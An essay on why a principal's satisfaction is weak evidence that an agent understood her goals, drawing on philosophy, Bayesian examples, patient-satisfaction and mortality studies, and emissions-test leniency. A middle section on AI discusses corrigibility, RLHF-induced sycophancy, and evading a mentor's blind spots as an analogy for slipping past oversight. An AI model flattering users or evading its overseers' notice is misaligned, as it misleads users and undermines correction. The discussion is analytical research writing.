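# Principal satisfaction as a misleading signal of whether an agent understood their goals

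## What a principal's satisfaction is supposed to show

People who have someone else act for them usually judge the work by whether they like the result, and if they do, they tend to assume the other person understood what they wanted. This assumption can be wrong in ordinary situations. Suppose a pregnant woman asks a decorator to paint the spare room with something safe for a nursery. She means a paint that gives off few fumes, but the decorator thinks she means one that survives crayons and a wet sponge, so he picks a tough, washable paint without considering fumes. She comes home to an evenly painted room with clean skirting boards, pays him gladly and leaves a five-star review.

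Economists would call the woman the principal, the person for whom someone else acts and whose goals they ought to serve. The decorator is her agent. An AI system can be an agent too. The decorator misread the goal, meaning he inferred something other than what she wanted. Her satisfaction is her feeling that he served her well. Her approval is that feeling as others can observe it, in a rating, a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or the absence of a complaint. A false positive is a case in which the principal is satisfied although the agent misread the goal.

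Her welfare is a further thing, which is how well her life actually goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the philosophical concept as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they pick an outcome the principal cares about, such as whether a patient survives or a pupil learns. For the woman with the yellow room, that outcome would be the quality of the air she and the baby breathe.

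### Feeling satisfied and getting what one wanted

The word "satisfaction" can be confusing because both people and desires can be satisfied. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) surveys the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. It says that a desire is fulfilled if and only if the thing desired happens, so nobody has to feel anything. In one of Heathwood's cases, a person strongly wants their spouse not to have an affair, but the spouse has one and the person never finds out. The deceived partner may feel perfectly content with the marriage even though that desire has failed. A desire can also be fulfilled without the person feeling satisfied, as in a case Heathwood takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, hopes very much that the stranger will recover, and never sees him again. The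 stranger recovers, but Parfit gets no satisfaction from this because he never hears about it.

The best-known illustration is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1974. *The Desire Machine* describes a version in which neuroscientists build a device that can simulate any experience you want. Most people feel that plugging in would not be good for them. According to Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), the main reason they give is that they want to actually do things in the world, not just seem to do them. If someone in the machine had always wanted to climb a mountain, she would give her simulated climb the highest rating, but that rating would not be evidence that she had climbed anything.

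Philosophers still disagree about what the experience machine shows. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual view that it refutes hedonism (the theory that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare) but leaves desire theories intact. Heathwood also discusses a version of the desire theory on which events that never enter or affect a person's experience cannot benefit or harm her, so the deceived spouse may have lost nothing. This dispute is only a limited problem for judging agents, because a misreading often does affect the principal's experience eventually, as when paint fumes give her a headache, whether or not she knows the paint is the cause.

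A harder complication is that people can want something that is bad for them. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie while unaware of a severe new allergy to cherries. A waiter who brings the pie has understood the order, but it is less clear that he has understood what the customer wants. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what the person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts, and some doctors have adopted something close to this as a professional standard. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) defines a "preference diagnosis" as the doctor's inference about what a patient would choose if fully informed. Information can change choices a good deal. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter article by the same three authors, cites a randomised trial in Toronto in which 75% of patients with stable angina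 preferred surgery without a decision aid and 58% did with one. By this stricter standard, a surgeon who gives a badly informed patient exactly the operation he asked for may have a happy patient but have misread his goal.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different worry in *The Standard of Living* (1985). He describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught to be satisfied with his lot. Sen doesn't think we can believe that this man is doing well. He argues that people in bad circumstances also lose hope and fear disappointment, so they learn to want only what is feasible. Unlike the man in the experience machine, who was wrong about the facts, Sen's man may know the facts but has come to want less. An agent could understand and fulfil his wants perfectly and earn sincere thanks, yet leave him deprived. A milder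 example is a customer who has only known bad decorators and is delighted with merely adequate work. Sen still treats desires as evidence about what people value, but he argues that this evidence is systematically distorted, most of all for those with the least.

### How the check works

An agent infers a goal from what the principal says and does, and acts on it. The principal sees part of the result, compares it with what she wanted, and approves or objects. People who treat her satisfaction as a check on the agent's understanding are relying on the result to look wrong to her if he inferred the wrong goal, and on her to say so.

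For that to happen, the misreading must change the result, and the change must be in a part of the result that she can see. Many washable paints are low in fumes, and if the decorator happened to pick one of those, he served her goal by luck. If he didn't, she can see the colour and tidiness of the work but can't detect the chemistry of the paint, or not for long once the windows have been open. A purer example comes from an American study, cited by Mulley and his co-authors in the shorter article, of patients with stable coronary disease who had a planned procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. Nearly 90% of them believed that it would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence to the contrary. A patient who then has no heart attack sees what he hoped to see, but he would very likely have seen the same without the procedure.

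She must then recognise the visible change as a fault, which takes some knowledge and a reasonably firm memory of what she asked for, and she must say so. Mulley and colleagues describe Susan, an illustrative patient of 78 with breast cancer and heart failure, who has a mastectomy on her surgeon's advice. Afterwards a friend of the same age tells her that she chose hormone therapy instead, because she expected to die of something else before the cancer did any harm. Susan realises that she would have chosen the same and feels intense regret, but she never mentions it again, and the surgeon doesn't find out. Susan is not a false positive, because she is not satisfied, but anyone who counts the absence of a complaint as approval would have recorded her as a success. It therefore helps to distinguish satisfaction from its outward signs.

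### Why the check matters for AI

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human preferences, defined an AI as intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. By this definition the decorator was aligned with his customer, because he was trying to give her the room she wanted, even though he was mistaken about which room that was. An AI could be intent aligned and make the same sort of mistake about something far more important, so anyone relying on the definition also needs to explain why such mistakes would be tolerable.

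In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI corrigible if it helps its users find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes and stay informed about what it is doing. The agent he describes considers the short-term preferences of its overseer, the person in charge of it. In one form, which he calls approval-directed, it represents those preferences by the overseer's answers to questions like "how happy would you be if I did this?" Even without a very accurate model of a human, the agent can predict that the overseer wants it to stop when she presses the off button, or that she does not want it to lie to her.

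Christiano argues that an agent that knows its overseer's preferences only approximately can still know that she would like the approximation to get better. It will therefore help her improve it, and it will build successors that share her preferences more closely than it does. Many different starting errors therefore lead to the same place. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" and compares the AI's path to a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does no lasting harm, rather than along a balance beam. He contrasts this AI with one that accepts correction only because doing so serves its own long-term values. If those values differ even slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries and the AI stops accepting correction.

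This is a good argument for wanting agents that accept correction, but someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected. The decorator would have readily repainted the room if the woman had objected, but she had no idea that there was anything to object to. A corrigible agent can help by telling her more ("I've used the washable one, is that what you meant?") so that she sees more of the result. Christiano's wish to remain informed and avoid unpleasant surprises covers this. But an agent that is confident in its misreading has little reason to think that this detail, out of hundreds, is the one to raise.

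*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later reply to Christiano, compares developing AI to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The tests quickly reveal leaks and drag, which can be fixed, but no number of them will show what a storm will do to the ship after ten years of wear. The post predicts that trial and error will clear away the detectable problems and then "run out of fuel". One of its examples is a person who imagines a mentor so well that he knows the mentor's blind spots. He can then avoid everything the mentor would notice and still pursue things the mentor would reject on reflection. The post allows that each problem caught improves the odds a little. Its much stronger conclusion, that this route to advanced AI is nearly certain to fail, rests on what it admits are gut-level estimates, which can be doubted. The more modest claim,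 that trial and error repairs only the faults somebody can detect, needs no estimates about future machines and also applies to human agents such as decorators.

Developers also use approval to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a language model produces two or more answers to the same request and a person marks the one she prefers. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. No one has to write down what the user was trying to achieve. RLHF can lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. It also makes approval both the target of the training and the evidence by which people later judge whether the training worked.

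### What one approval is worth

How much should one satisfied principal raise our confidence that the agent understood her? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer once we know how often principals are satisfied in each case. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

odds of understanding after satisfaction = odds before × likelihood ratio

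The likelihood ratio is the probability of satisfaction when the agent understood the goal, divided by its probability when he misread it. If the ratio is 1, satisfaction is no evidence of whether the agent understood the goal.

In an invented trade, agents understand 80% of the goals that principals give them. Principals are satisfied 90% of the time when the agent understood the goal and 75% of the time when the agent misread it. The likelihood ratio for satisfaction is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so a satisfied principal raises the odds that the agent understood from 4 to 1 to 4.8 to 1. This is a probability of about 83%, a gain of three percentage points. Dissatisfaction is more informative, because its ratio of 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 lowers the odds to 1.6 to 1, or about 62%.

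In a hypothetical set of 1,000 jobs, agents understand the principal's goals in 800 and misread them in 200. The principal is satisfied in 720 of the 800 jobs where the agent understood the goals, and in 150 of the 200 where the agent misread them. So 150 of the 870 satisfied principals, about one in six, had an agent who misread their goals. Of the 130 dissatisfied principals, 80 had an agent who understood their goals but disappointed them in some other way. Dissatisfaction therefore follows only 50 of the 200 misreadings.

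Modest assumptions are enough to produce a 75% satisfaction rate among principals whose agent misunderstood their goal. Suppose that 10% of principals are dissatisfied however well the agent understood them. Suppose also that half of all misreadings change the result, that the principal can see half of those changes, and that she recognises two thirds of the visible ones as faults. Then only one misreading in six gives her an additional reason to be dissatisfied. Principals in the other five sixths of cases are satisfied at the usual rate of 90%, and 90% of five sixths is 75%.

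How strongly a principal's satisfaction indicates understanding depends on how often principals are satisfied after a misreading. The next table varies that figure and keeps the 80% and the 90% fixed.

| Satisfied when the agent misread the goal | Likelihood ratio of satisfaction | Probability of understanding, given satisfaction | Probability of understanding, given dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
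| 10% | 9 | 97% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 88% | 44% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 83% | 62% |
| 90% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 79% | 89% |

In the bottom row, satisfaction is weak evidence that the agent misunderstood the principal's goals. This can happen when misunderstanding makes the agent more pleasant to deal with. For example, if a novelist wants hard criticism of her manuscript but her friend assumes she wants encouragement, she may well enjoy their conversation more than if he had understood her.

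The table covers a single approval. Several approvals can be stronger evidence than one, but only to the extent that each reflects something the others missed, unlike five compliments on the same yellow wall.

### Understood, served, pleased

To estimate the likelihood ratio for a real trade, a researcher would need to know, for each job, whether the agent understood the goal, whether his action served it, and whether the principal was pleased. The answers can combine in almost any way. The decorator who picks a low-fume paint by luck has served a goal that he misread. Another decorator might understand exactly what the woman wants but fail to provide it because the tin he buys has a false label, and she is just as pleased.

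Most studies measure only whether the agent served the goal and whether the principal was pleased. Ratings are easy to collect, and outcomes such as deaths or exam marks are often on file. To measure understanding, researchers have to ask the agent what he thinks the principal wants, ask the principal separately, and compare the two answers.

Researchers in cancer care have compared what professionals think patients want with what patients say they want, and the results at first look contradictory. Mulley and colleagues report from a 2010 study that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, and 59% did. Wessels, de Graeff and colleagues (2010), in *Are health care professionals able to judge cancer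 patients' health care preferences*, found closer agreement. They asked 386 Dutch cancer patients how important various aspects of care were to them, and asked 60 professionals, mostly nurses, to predict patients' answers on the same questionnaire. The two groups ranked the aspects in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their scores differed significantly on 8 of 21 scales and 2 of 8 single items. The biggest gap was on modern hospital equipment, which patients scored at 84 out of 100 and professionals expected them to score at 66.

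The two findings can be reconciled. Wessels and colleagues asked about care in general, where almost everyone ranks expertise above coffee in the waiting room. Professionals can get that ranking right and still badly misjudge what patients want from a particular operation. Both comparisons also concern groups, and a doctor who knows exactly what the average patient wants can still misread an individual one. Wessels and colleagues note that they asked about the average patient. Neither comparison matches a doctor's understanding of a patient with that same patient's satisfaction, so neither yields a likelihood ratio.

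When only outcomes and ratings are available, one has to infer from them whether the agent understood the principal's goals. If a principal is pleased with a bad outcome, this shows that her satisfaction is not a reliable sign of success, but the failure could have come from a misread goal, clumsy work or bad luck. Such cases are still relevant to understanding, because a principal learns whether her agent understood her mainly from what he did, and if she cannot tell good service from bad, she can learn little from the result. Her main alternative is the conversation beforehand, in which an agent may repeat her wishes back correctly or may just be a good listener.

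## Patient satisfaction, requested treatment and death rates

Researchers can test on an unusually large scale whether patients' satisfaction reflects the quality of their care, because American agencies survey huge numbers of patients and official records show which of them later died. The results matter in practice because many health plans consider patients' ratings when setting doctors' pay, on the assumption that satisfied patients are being treated well.

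### Two studies of satisfaction and death

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), a study from the University of California, Davis, cast doubt on this assumption. The researchers used a national survey in which a representative sample of Americans answer questions about their health and medical care over two years. They studied 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor at least once in the previous year. These patients said how often their doctors and other clinicians had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect for what they had to say and spent enough time with them. They also rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers and sorted the patients into four groups, from least to most satisfied. They then looked at the care the patients used in the following year and, for 36,428 of them, at deaths over an average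 of 3.9 years.

After the researchers adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, illness and earlier use of care, the most satisfied patients died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). The data are reasonably compatible with a difference as small as 5% or as large as 53%. The most satisfied patients also had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, 8.8% higher total spending and 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs. Their odds of visiting an emergency department were 8% lower, though chance could just about explain that difference.

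Fenton and colleagues checked whether the link arose because very sick people see a lot of their doctors, come to depend on them and then die. When they left out the sickest patients, judged by self-rated health and the number of chronic diseases, the ratio rose to 1.44. The most satisfied patients also described themselves as healthier, on average, than the least satisfied did. But the two middle groups had ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, neither detectably different from 1. If pleasing patients were dangerous, one would expect a higher death rate in these groups too.

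Several of the same researchers later repeated the analysis with more people. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) used the same five questions with 92,952 adults who took part between 2000 and 2015. It counted only deaths during each person's two years in the survey, as reported by a relative or neighbour, so it included fewer deaths than the first study (907, against 1,396). The researchers made the comparison three times, adjusting for more factors each time.

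| Satisfaction | Adjusted for demographics | Adjusted for self-reported health as well | Adjusted for smoking, diseases and use of care as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least satisfied quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Third quarter | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Most satisfied quarter | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

These are odds ratios for death, but they can be read as ratios of death rates because only about 1% of the people died. After adjustment for age, sex, race, education, income, region and insurance, satisfaction had no detectable link with death, and the odds ratio for the most satisfied quarter was 0.91 (interval 0.73 to 1.14). After further adjustment for people's ratings of their own general health and their scores on a short questionnaire about physical and mental health, that ratio rose to 1.57 (interval 1.25 to 1.98), and the risk of death increased steadily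 from each satisfaction group to the next.

The link appeared only in women. Women in the survey generally died at a lower rate than men, but women in the most satisfied quarter did not. Jerant and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They found it while checking whether the link varied with age, race, income, education and other characteristics, and checking that many gives a fair chance of finding a difference that isn't real. They call their explanations speculative.

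### How an adjustment can produce a link

Both columns of that table cover the same deaths, so the increase from 0.91 to 1.57 comes entirely from the adjustment for health. The adjustment could have produced this increase in two different ways.

One explanation is that the adjustment revealed a harm that the satisfied patients' better health had masked. In the 2019 study, 25.5% of the most satisfied patients called their health excellent, compared with 17.0% of everyone else. People in excellent health die less often, so if satisfaction had nothing to do with death, the most satisfied patients should have had a lower death rate before the adjustment. Their rate was roughly the same as everyone else's, which suggests that something was offsetting the advantage of better health. Comparing only people who report the same health removes that advantage and makes the harm visible.

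The other possibility is that the adjustment created the link. Some people are cheerful and give high ratings on any form, whether it asks about their doctor or their health. In a hypothetical group of 4,000 patients, half are cheerful and half are gloomy. Each half contains 1,000 people who are well, of whom 1% die, and 1,000 who are ill, of whom 4% die. The cheerful patients are satisfied with their doctors and the gloomy ones are dissatisfied, though the doctors treat them all alike. Among the cheerful, everyone who is well and half of those who are ill report good health. Among the gloomy, half of those who are well report good health and everyone else reports poor health.

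| | Deaths among those who say their health is good | Deaths among those who say their health is poor | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 30 of 1,500 (2%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) |
| Dissatisfied | 5 of 500 (1%) | 45 of 1,500 (3%) | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) |

Overall, the satisfied and dissatisfied patients die at the same rate. But among patients who report good health, the satisfied ones die at twice the rate of the dissatisfied, because they include many cheerful people who are ill. Among those who report poor health, the satisfied also do worse, because many of the gloomy people in that group are well. A researcher who adjusted for self-reported health would conclude that satisfaction is linked to a higher death rate, even though no doctor in the example has harmed anyone.

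The table would be the same if everybody described their health accurately and the care that pleased patients killed one in a hundred of them. So a link that appears only after this kind of adjustment can't by itself show that satisfying patients is dangerous.

Jerant and colleagues have an argument against the second explanation. If cheerful people were hiding illnesses, adding information about diseases, prescriptions and hospital stays should have exposed some of them and weakened the link. Instead the ratio rose from 1.57 to 1.59. I would count this in their favour if the added information were better, but patients reported the diseases themselves, and the number of diseases barely predicted death in the final model. Hospital stays and emergency visits did predict it, so the hidden illnesses would have to be ones that had not yet put people in hospital. That is possible, but it makes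 the second explanation narrower than it first looks.

Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), several of them specialists in patient surveys, reanalyzed the 2012 data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They sorted the deaths by whether good medical care could have prevented them. If doctors who please their patients were giving worse care, we would expect the link between satisfaction and death to appear in the preventable deaths. It was statistically significant only for the deaths that care could not have prevented and for all deaths combined. This result is not decisive, because splitting the deaths leaves fewer in each group, and a real link can then miss significance by chance. The deaths that care can prevent are also not the same as the deaths that too much care can cause.

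Two other findings from the reanalysis cast more doubt on the link between satisfaction and death. More than half of the patients had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale a year later, so a single rating is a poor guide to how a patient will feel about her care for the rest of her life. Only one of the five questions, about whether clinicians spent enough time with the patient, had a significant link with death. This would fit an explanation that Jerant and colleagues discuss, in which clinicians pay more attention to patients who are near death. Doctors may well spend longer with patients they know are dying, and those patients may appreciate the extra time.

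Jerant and colleagues reply that the most satisfied patients rated their own health as better, which one would not expect of people near death. This is true on average, but some very sick patients were also highly satisfied. In the 2012 study, after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, patients who called their health poor had 33% higher odds of being in the most satisfied quarter than those who called it excellent. A few hundred very sick but highly satisfied patients could greatly affect the results of a study with so few deaths.

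Which column of the 2019 results to use depends on the question. Judging the doctors requires adjusting for how healthy their patients were to begin with, even though this adjustment could itself create a link between satisfaction and death. But if all we know about a woman is that she is 60 and delighted with her doctor, the first column is the one to use to estimate her chance of surviving the next two years, and her satisfaction makes almost no difference to that estimate.

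### Hospitals with happier patients

Most other research has found that satisfaction and good care go together. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (Trinh, Fortier and Kain, 2019) describes a 2013 review by Doyle and colleagues of 55 studies that compared patients' experience with the safety and effectiveness of their care. It found a positive association in 77% of cases, none in 22% and a negative one in less than 1%. These percentages must count separate associations within the studies, since a single study out of 55 would be almost 2%. The count treats weak and strong associations equally, but positive associations still far outnumbered negative ones.

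Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, similarly found that patients who report better experiences tend to follow medical advice more closely, have better clinical outcomes and use less health care. Hospitals with better patient experience scores also tend to be safer. However, Trinh and colleagues cite a study of 373 medical practices that found no significant association between patients' experience and clinical outcomes. Newer work has not settled the matter. Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026), in *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, searched seven databases for hospital studies of patient experience and outcomes, but their search stops at 2022 and they describe the studies without pooling the results.

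Nearly all of this research has the same weakness as the mortality studies, because patients who choose different doctors or hospitals differ in other ways too. Random assignment would remove those differences, and *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) uses something close to it in the way ambulances are dispatched. (This is a different Doyle from the author of the 2013 review.) Several ambulance companies often serve the same area, and which one turns up depends mostly on whose turn it is or who is free. The companies tend to favour different hospitals. In one study the paper cites, of patients who lived in the same New York postal codes as public hospitals, fire department ambulances took 64% to those hospitals, while private non-profit ambulances took 29%. Two neighbours with the same broken hip can therefore end up in different hospitals more or less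 by luck.

The economists used the records of 546,700 emergency admissions under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. For each patient, they averaged the satisfaction scores of the hospitals where her ambulance company took its other patients. Each hospital's score came from surveys of earlier patients, so the patient's own opinion did not affect it. The economists then compared patients from the same postal code, with the same diagnosis, whose ambulance companies tended to use hospitals with different scores.

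Being taken to a hospital with a satisfaction score 10 points higher (the average was 67) lowered a patient's chance of dying within a year by 2.8 percentage points, give or take about two points. These patients were very sick, and 37% of them died within the year, so this is a reduction of about 8%. The chance of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days fell by 2.1 points. Deaths within 30 days fell by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. When the economists accounted for three other measures of hospital quality, such as how reliably a hospital gives recommended treatments, the effect on one-year deaths shrank to 2.1 points and its statistical significance became borderline. Satisfaction scores seem to reflect partly what those measures capture and partly something else.

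The ambulances determined which hospital patients went to, but not how satisfied they were, so the result doesn't mean that cheering up a patient with a broken hip will help her live longer. A more likely explanation is that hospitals with attentive nurses and good organisation both please their patients and keep more of them alive. That is enough for this report, because satisfaction can be a sign of good care without causing it. *Patient satisfaction, patients leaving hospital against medical advice and mortality* (Grillo Ruggieri, Berta and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern across 405 wards in Italian university hospitals, using a cruder sign of dissatisfaction. Wards where more patients left against medical advice also had higher death rates. This held for surgical wards, but there was no significant association on medical ones.

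Better-liked hospitals can save lives even if the best-liked doctors' patients die sooner, or at least no later, than other patients. The following invented example of two hospitals with 1,000 patients each shows how.

| | Deaths among satisfied patients | Deaths among dissatisfied patients | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 32 of 800 (4%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Hospital B | 28 of 400 (7%) | 36 of 600 (6%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |

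Suppose Hospital A has more satisfied patients and a lower death rate than Hospital B, so someone who chose between them by satisfaction ratings would choose correctly. Within each hospital, however, satisfied patients die slightly more often than dissatisfied ones. A satisfied patient in Hospital A therefore has no reason to think she is doing better than a dissatisfied patient there.

A single patient's rating depends partly on her temperament, so it is less informative than an average. A hospital's score combines ratings from many patients, so differences in temperament largely cancel out, and the agency that publishes it also adjusts for characteristics such as age and education. Jerant and colleagues cite several studies of ordinary doctor's visits in which differences between patients explained more of the variation in satisfaction than differences between clinicians did.

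The patients also differ in how much they can ask for. Somebody who arrives by ambulance after a stroke can't realistically request a particular drug, and the staff have little opportunity to please her with a treatment she doesn't need. We therefore can't learn much from the ambulance study about visits to a family doctor, where people often arrive with a request.

### Do doctors please patients by granting requests?

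Fenton and colleagues suspected that patients' requests explained their result. In their account, patients ask for scans, drugs and procedures of little use to them, doctors who want good ratings agree, and the patients leave satisfied, but the unnecessary treatment harms some of them. Evidence supports the earlier steps. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. The same group found in a 2018 study that patients were less satisfied when clinicians refused their requests, which Jerant and colleagues count as support for the theory.

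Antibiotics for sinus infections are a good test case, because most of these infections get better without them and the drugs can do harm. *Low-Value Antibiotic Prescribing and Clinical Factors Influencing Patient Satisfaction* (Sharp et al., 2017) examined 5,169 visits for uncomplicated sinusitis at Kaiser Permanente, a large health organisation in southern California. A rating was favourable if the patient's answers to ten questions averaged at least 9 out of 10, the score at which doctors there received a small bonus. Patients gave favourable ratings after 79.5% of the visits where they were prescribed an antibiotic and 75.4% of those where they weren't.

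If an unnecessary antibiotic prescription counts as bad service, patients were 0.95 times as likely to give a favourable rating after good service as after bad (75.4 divided by 79.5). This likelihood ratio is just below 1, so a favourable rating was very faint evidence that the doctor had prescribed unnecessarily. The overall rate of favourable ratings suggests that about 90% of the patients received antibiotics. Among happy patients, the share would be about 90.5%. These figures may be inaccurate, since only 18% of patients returned the survey and those who received antibiotics may have been sicker. But the error would have to be large for satisfaction to be good evidence of proper prescribing.

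The link looks stronger in telemedicine, where patients usually talk to a doctor they have never met. The New England Journal of Medicine's blog post *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018) summarises a study by Kathryn Martinez and colleagues of 8,437 patients with respiratory infections. Two thirds of them received an antibiotic, but individual doctors' prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90%, far too wide a range for differences in their patients' illnesses to explain. Doctors who prescribed more had higher ratings. The correlation was 0.41, so prescribing accounted for about a sixth (0.41²) of the variation in doctors' ratings. Martinez told WHYY, in *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles*, that this creates a very problematic incentive for physicians. AI developers face much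 the same incentive when users reward a model for validating them.

*Physician Characteristics and Treatment Modalities in Relation to Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Berkovich and Leff, 2019) compared patients' ratings of 115 family doctors near Philadelphia with what the doctors prescribed, and found only a partial link. Ratings had no significant relationship with antibiotics for respiratory illness or scans for back pain. They did rise with prescriptions of narcotics for back pain and of stimulants for patients who complained of depression, anxiety or fatigue. Because the ratings were anonymous, it is unclear whether the patients who received these drugs gave the higher ratings. Highly rated doctors also had more patients who were up to date with mammograms and colonoscopies, which patients rarely enjoy but good doctors encourage.

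The last step in the theory, from unnecessary treatment to death, is the weakest. Patients in the 2012 study died at a rate of about 1% a year, so a rate 26% higher means roughly one extra death a year for every 400 patients. For every 100 patients, the most satisfied quarter had about one extra patient admitted to hospital each year. If unnecessary admissions were causing the extra deaths, about one in four of them would have to be fatal, which is very hard to believe. Even the lowest figure in the confidence interval, a 5% higher death rate, would require one in twenty to be fatal. Drugs, especially opioids, could account for some of the extra deaths, but these patients spent only 9.1% more on prescriptions of all kinds. Granting requests probably raises satisfaction a little and probably harms some patients, but it is unlikely to produce a difference in death rates as large as the one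 Fenton and colleagues reported.

Fenton and colleagues acknowledge a more hopeful reply to the theory, citing several studies in which patients stayed satisfied without getting what they had asked for, because the doctor took their concerns seriously. A doctor might examine a patient's sinuses, explain why a virus is the likely cause, suggest something for the pain and tell her when to come back if it doesn't clear up. The sinusitis study fits this, since three quarters of the patients who left without antibiotics still gave favourable ratings. Seeing one's own doctor instead of a stranger roughly doubled the odds of a favourable rating, while an antibiotic raised them by about a quarter. Talking through a patient's concerns takes longer, though, and Jerant and colleagues warn that even a doctor who does it skilfully may get a poor rating.

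It is reassuring that doctors can refuse a bad request without ruining their scores, but this also gives us less reason to trust the scores. If a kind and thorough explanation can keep a patient satisfied when the doctor is right to refuse, it can presumably do the same when the doctor is wrong. Trinh and colleagues point out that surgical patients can't see how well the surgeon or anaesthetist did the technical work. Like the woman with the newly painted nursery, they judge by what they can see, which is mostly how well the staff communicated and whether they seemed to care.

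### Whether the doctor knew what the patient wanted

All of these studies compare satisfaction with how well the care turned out. None of the researchers who studied mortality asked whether the clinician had understood the patient's goals. Their closest question was how often clinicians listened carefully, and a patient can answer "always" about a doctor who listened carefully and drew the wrong conclusion. Careful listening probably helps doctors understand what patients want, so the answers may partly reflect that understanding, but nobody has checked them against what the patients wanted.

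Death is also an imperfect measure of whether a doctor served a patient, because patients want things besides a long life. In research that Mulley and colleagues cite, about four in ten patients considering chemotherapy did not make living as long as possible a top priority. Suppose a man of 84 with a failing heart would rather spend his last months at home than return to hospital for treatment that might give him another year. His doctor understands this and arranges it, and he gives her the highest rating on every question before dying in the spring. In the mortality data, he is indistinguishable from a man whose doctor pleased him with a dangerous drug. If there are enough patients like him, some of the link between satisfaction and death comes from doctors who understood their patients.

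The opposite case, in which a doctor misunderstands the patient's goal but still gets a high rating, is just as hard to see. Suppose a woman asks for an antibiotic because she wants her voice back in time to sing at her sister's wedding on Saturday. The doctor assumes she wants the antibiotic itself and prescribes it, though rest and a different medicine would have given her a better chance. Her infection clears up by Saturday, as it would have without the antibiotic, so she thanks him and gives him a 10. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what each doctor thought the patient wanted with what the patient actually wanted, then check whether patients whose doctors got it wrong gave lower ratings.

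## Customers who prefer a lenient inspector

The doctor who prescribed an antibiotic to a woman who wanted her voice back misread her goal. A mechanic who tests cars for exhaust emissions rarely makes that mistake, because nearly everyone who brings him an old car wants it to pass. If the car pollutes too much, he can please the owner only by doing the test badly.

An emissions inspector has two principals. The state licenses him to find polluting cars, while the driver pays him and decides whether to come back next year. The state seldom sees what he does, so his income depends mostly on the driver's satisfaction. If he passes a car that should have failed, the pollution mostly harms people other than the driver.

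### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most of the stations also repaired cars. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't attract drivers by charging less, but they could by being quicker, cleaner or more lenient.

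The test relies on fault codes stored by the car's computer. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the codes beforehand. The computer then shows that some of its self-checks have not yet run again, but the rules allowed two unfinished checks for cars up to model year 2000 and one for newer cars. This made cheating easier with the older cars.

Bennett and colleagues couldn't observe cheating directly, so they inferred leniency from pass rates. One car may be unusually clean for its age, but it's unlikely that all the cars a station tests are. They adjusted for the area, the year, and each car's make, model, age and mileage, then looked at whether cars passed more often at stations with more rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks).

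On average, 93% of cars passed, and each additional rival raised that figure by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, about one in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have been failed over the four years if no station had had a rival nearby.

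The effect was concentrated where one would expect if stations were cheating to keep customers.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 |
| Cars up to model year 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 | 0.00 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |

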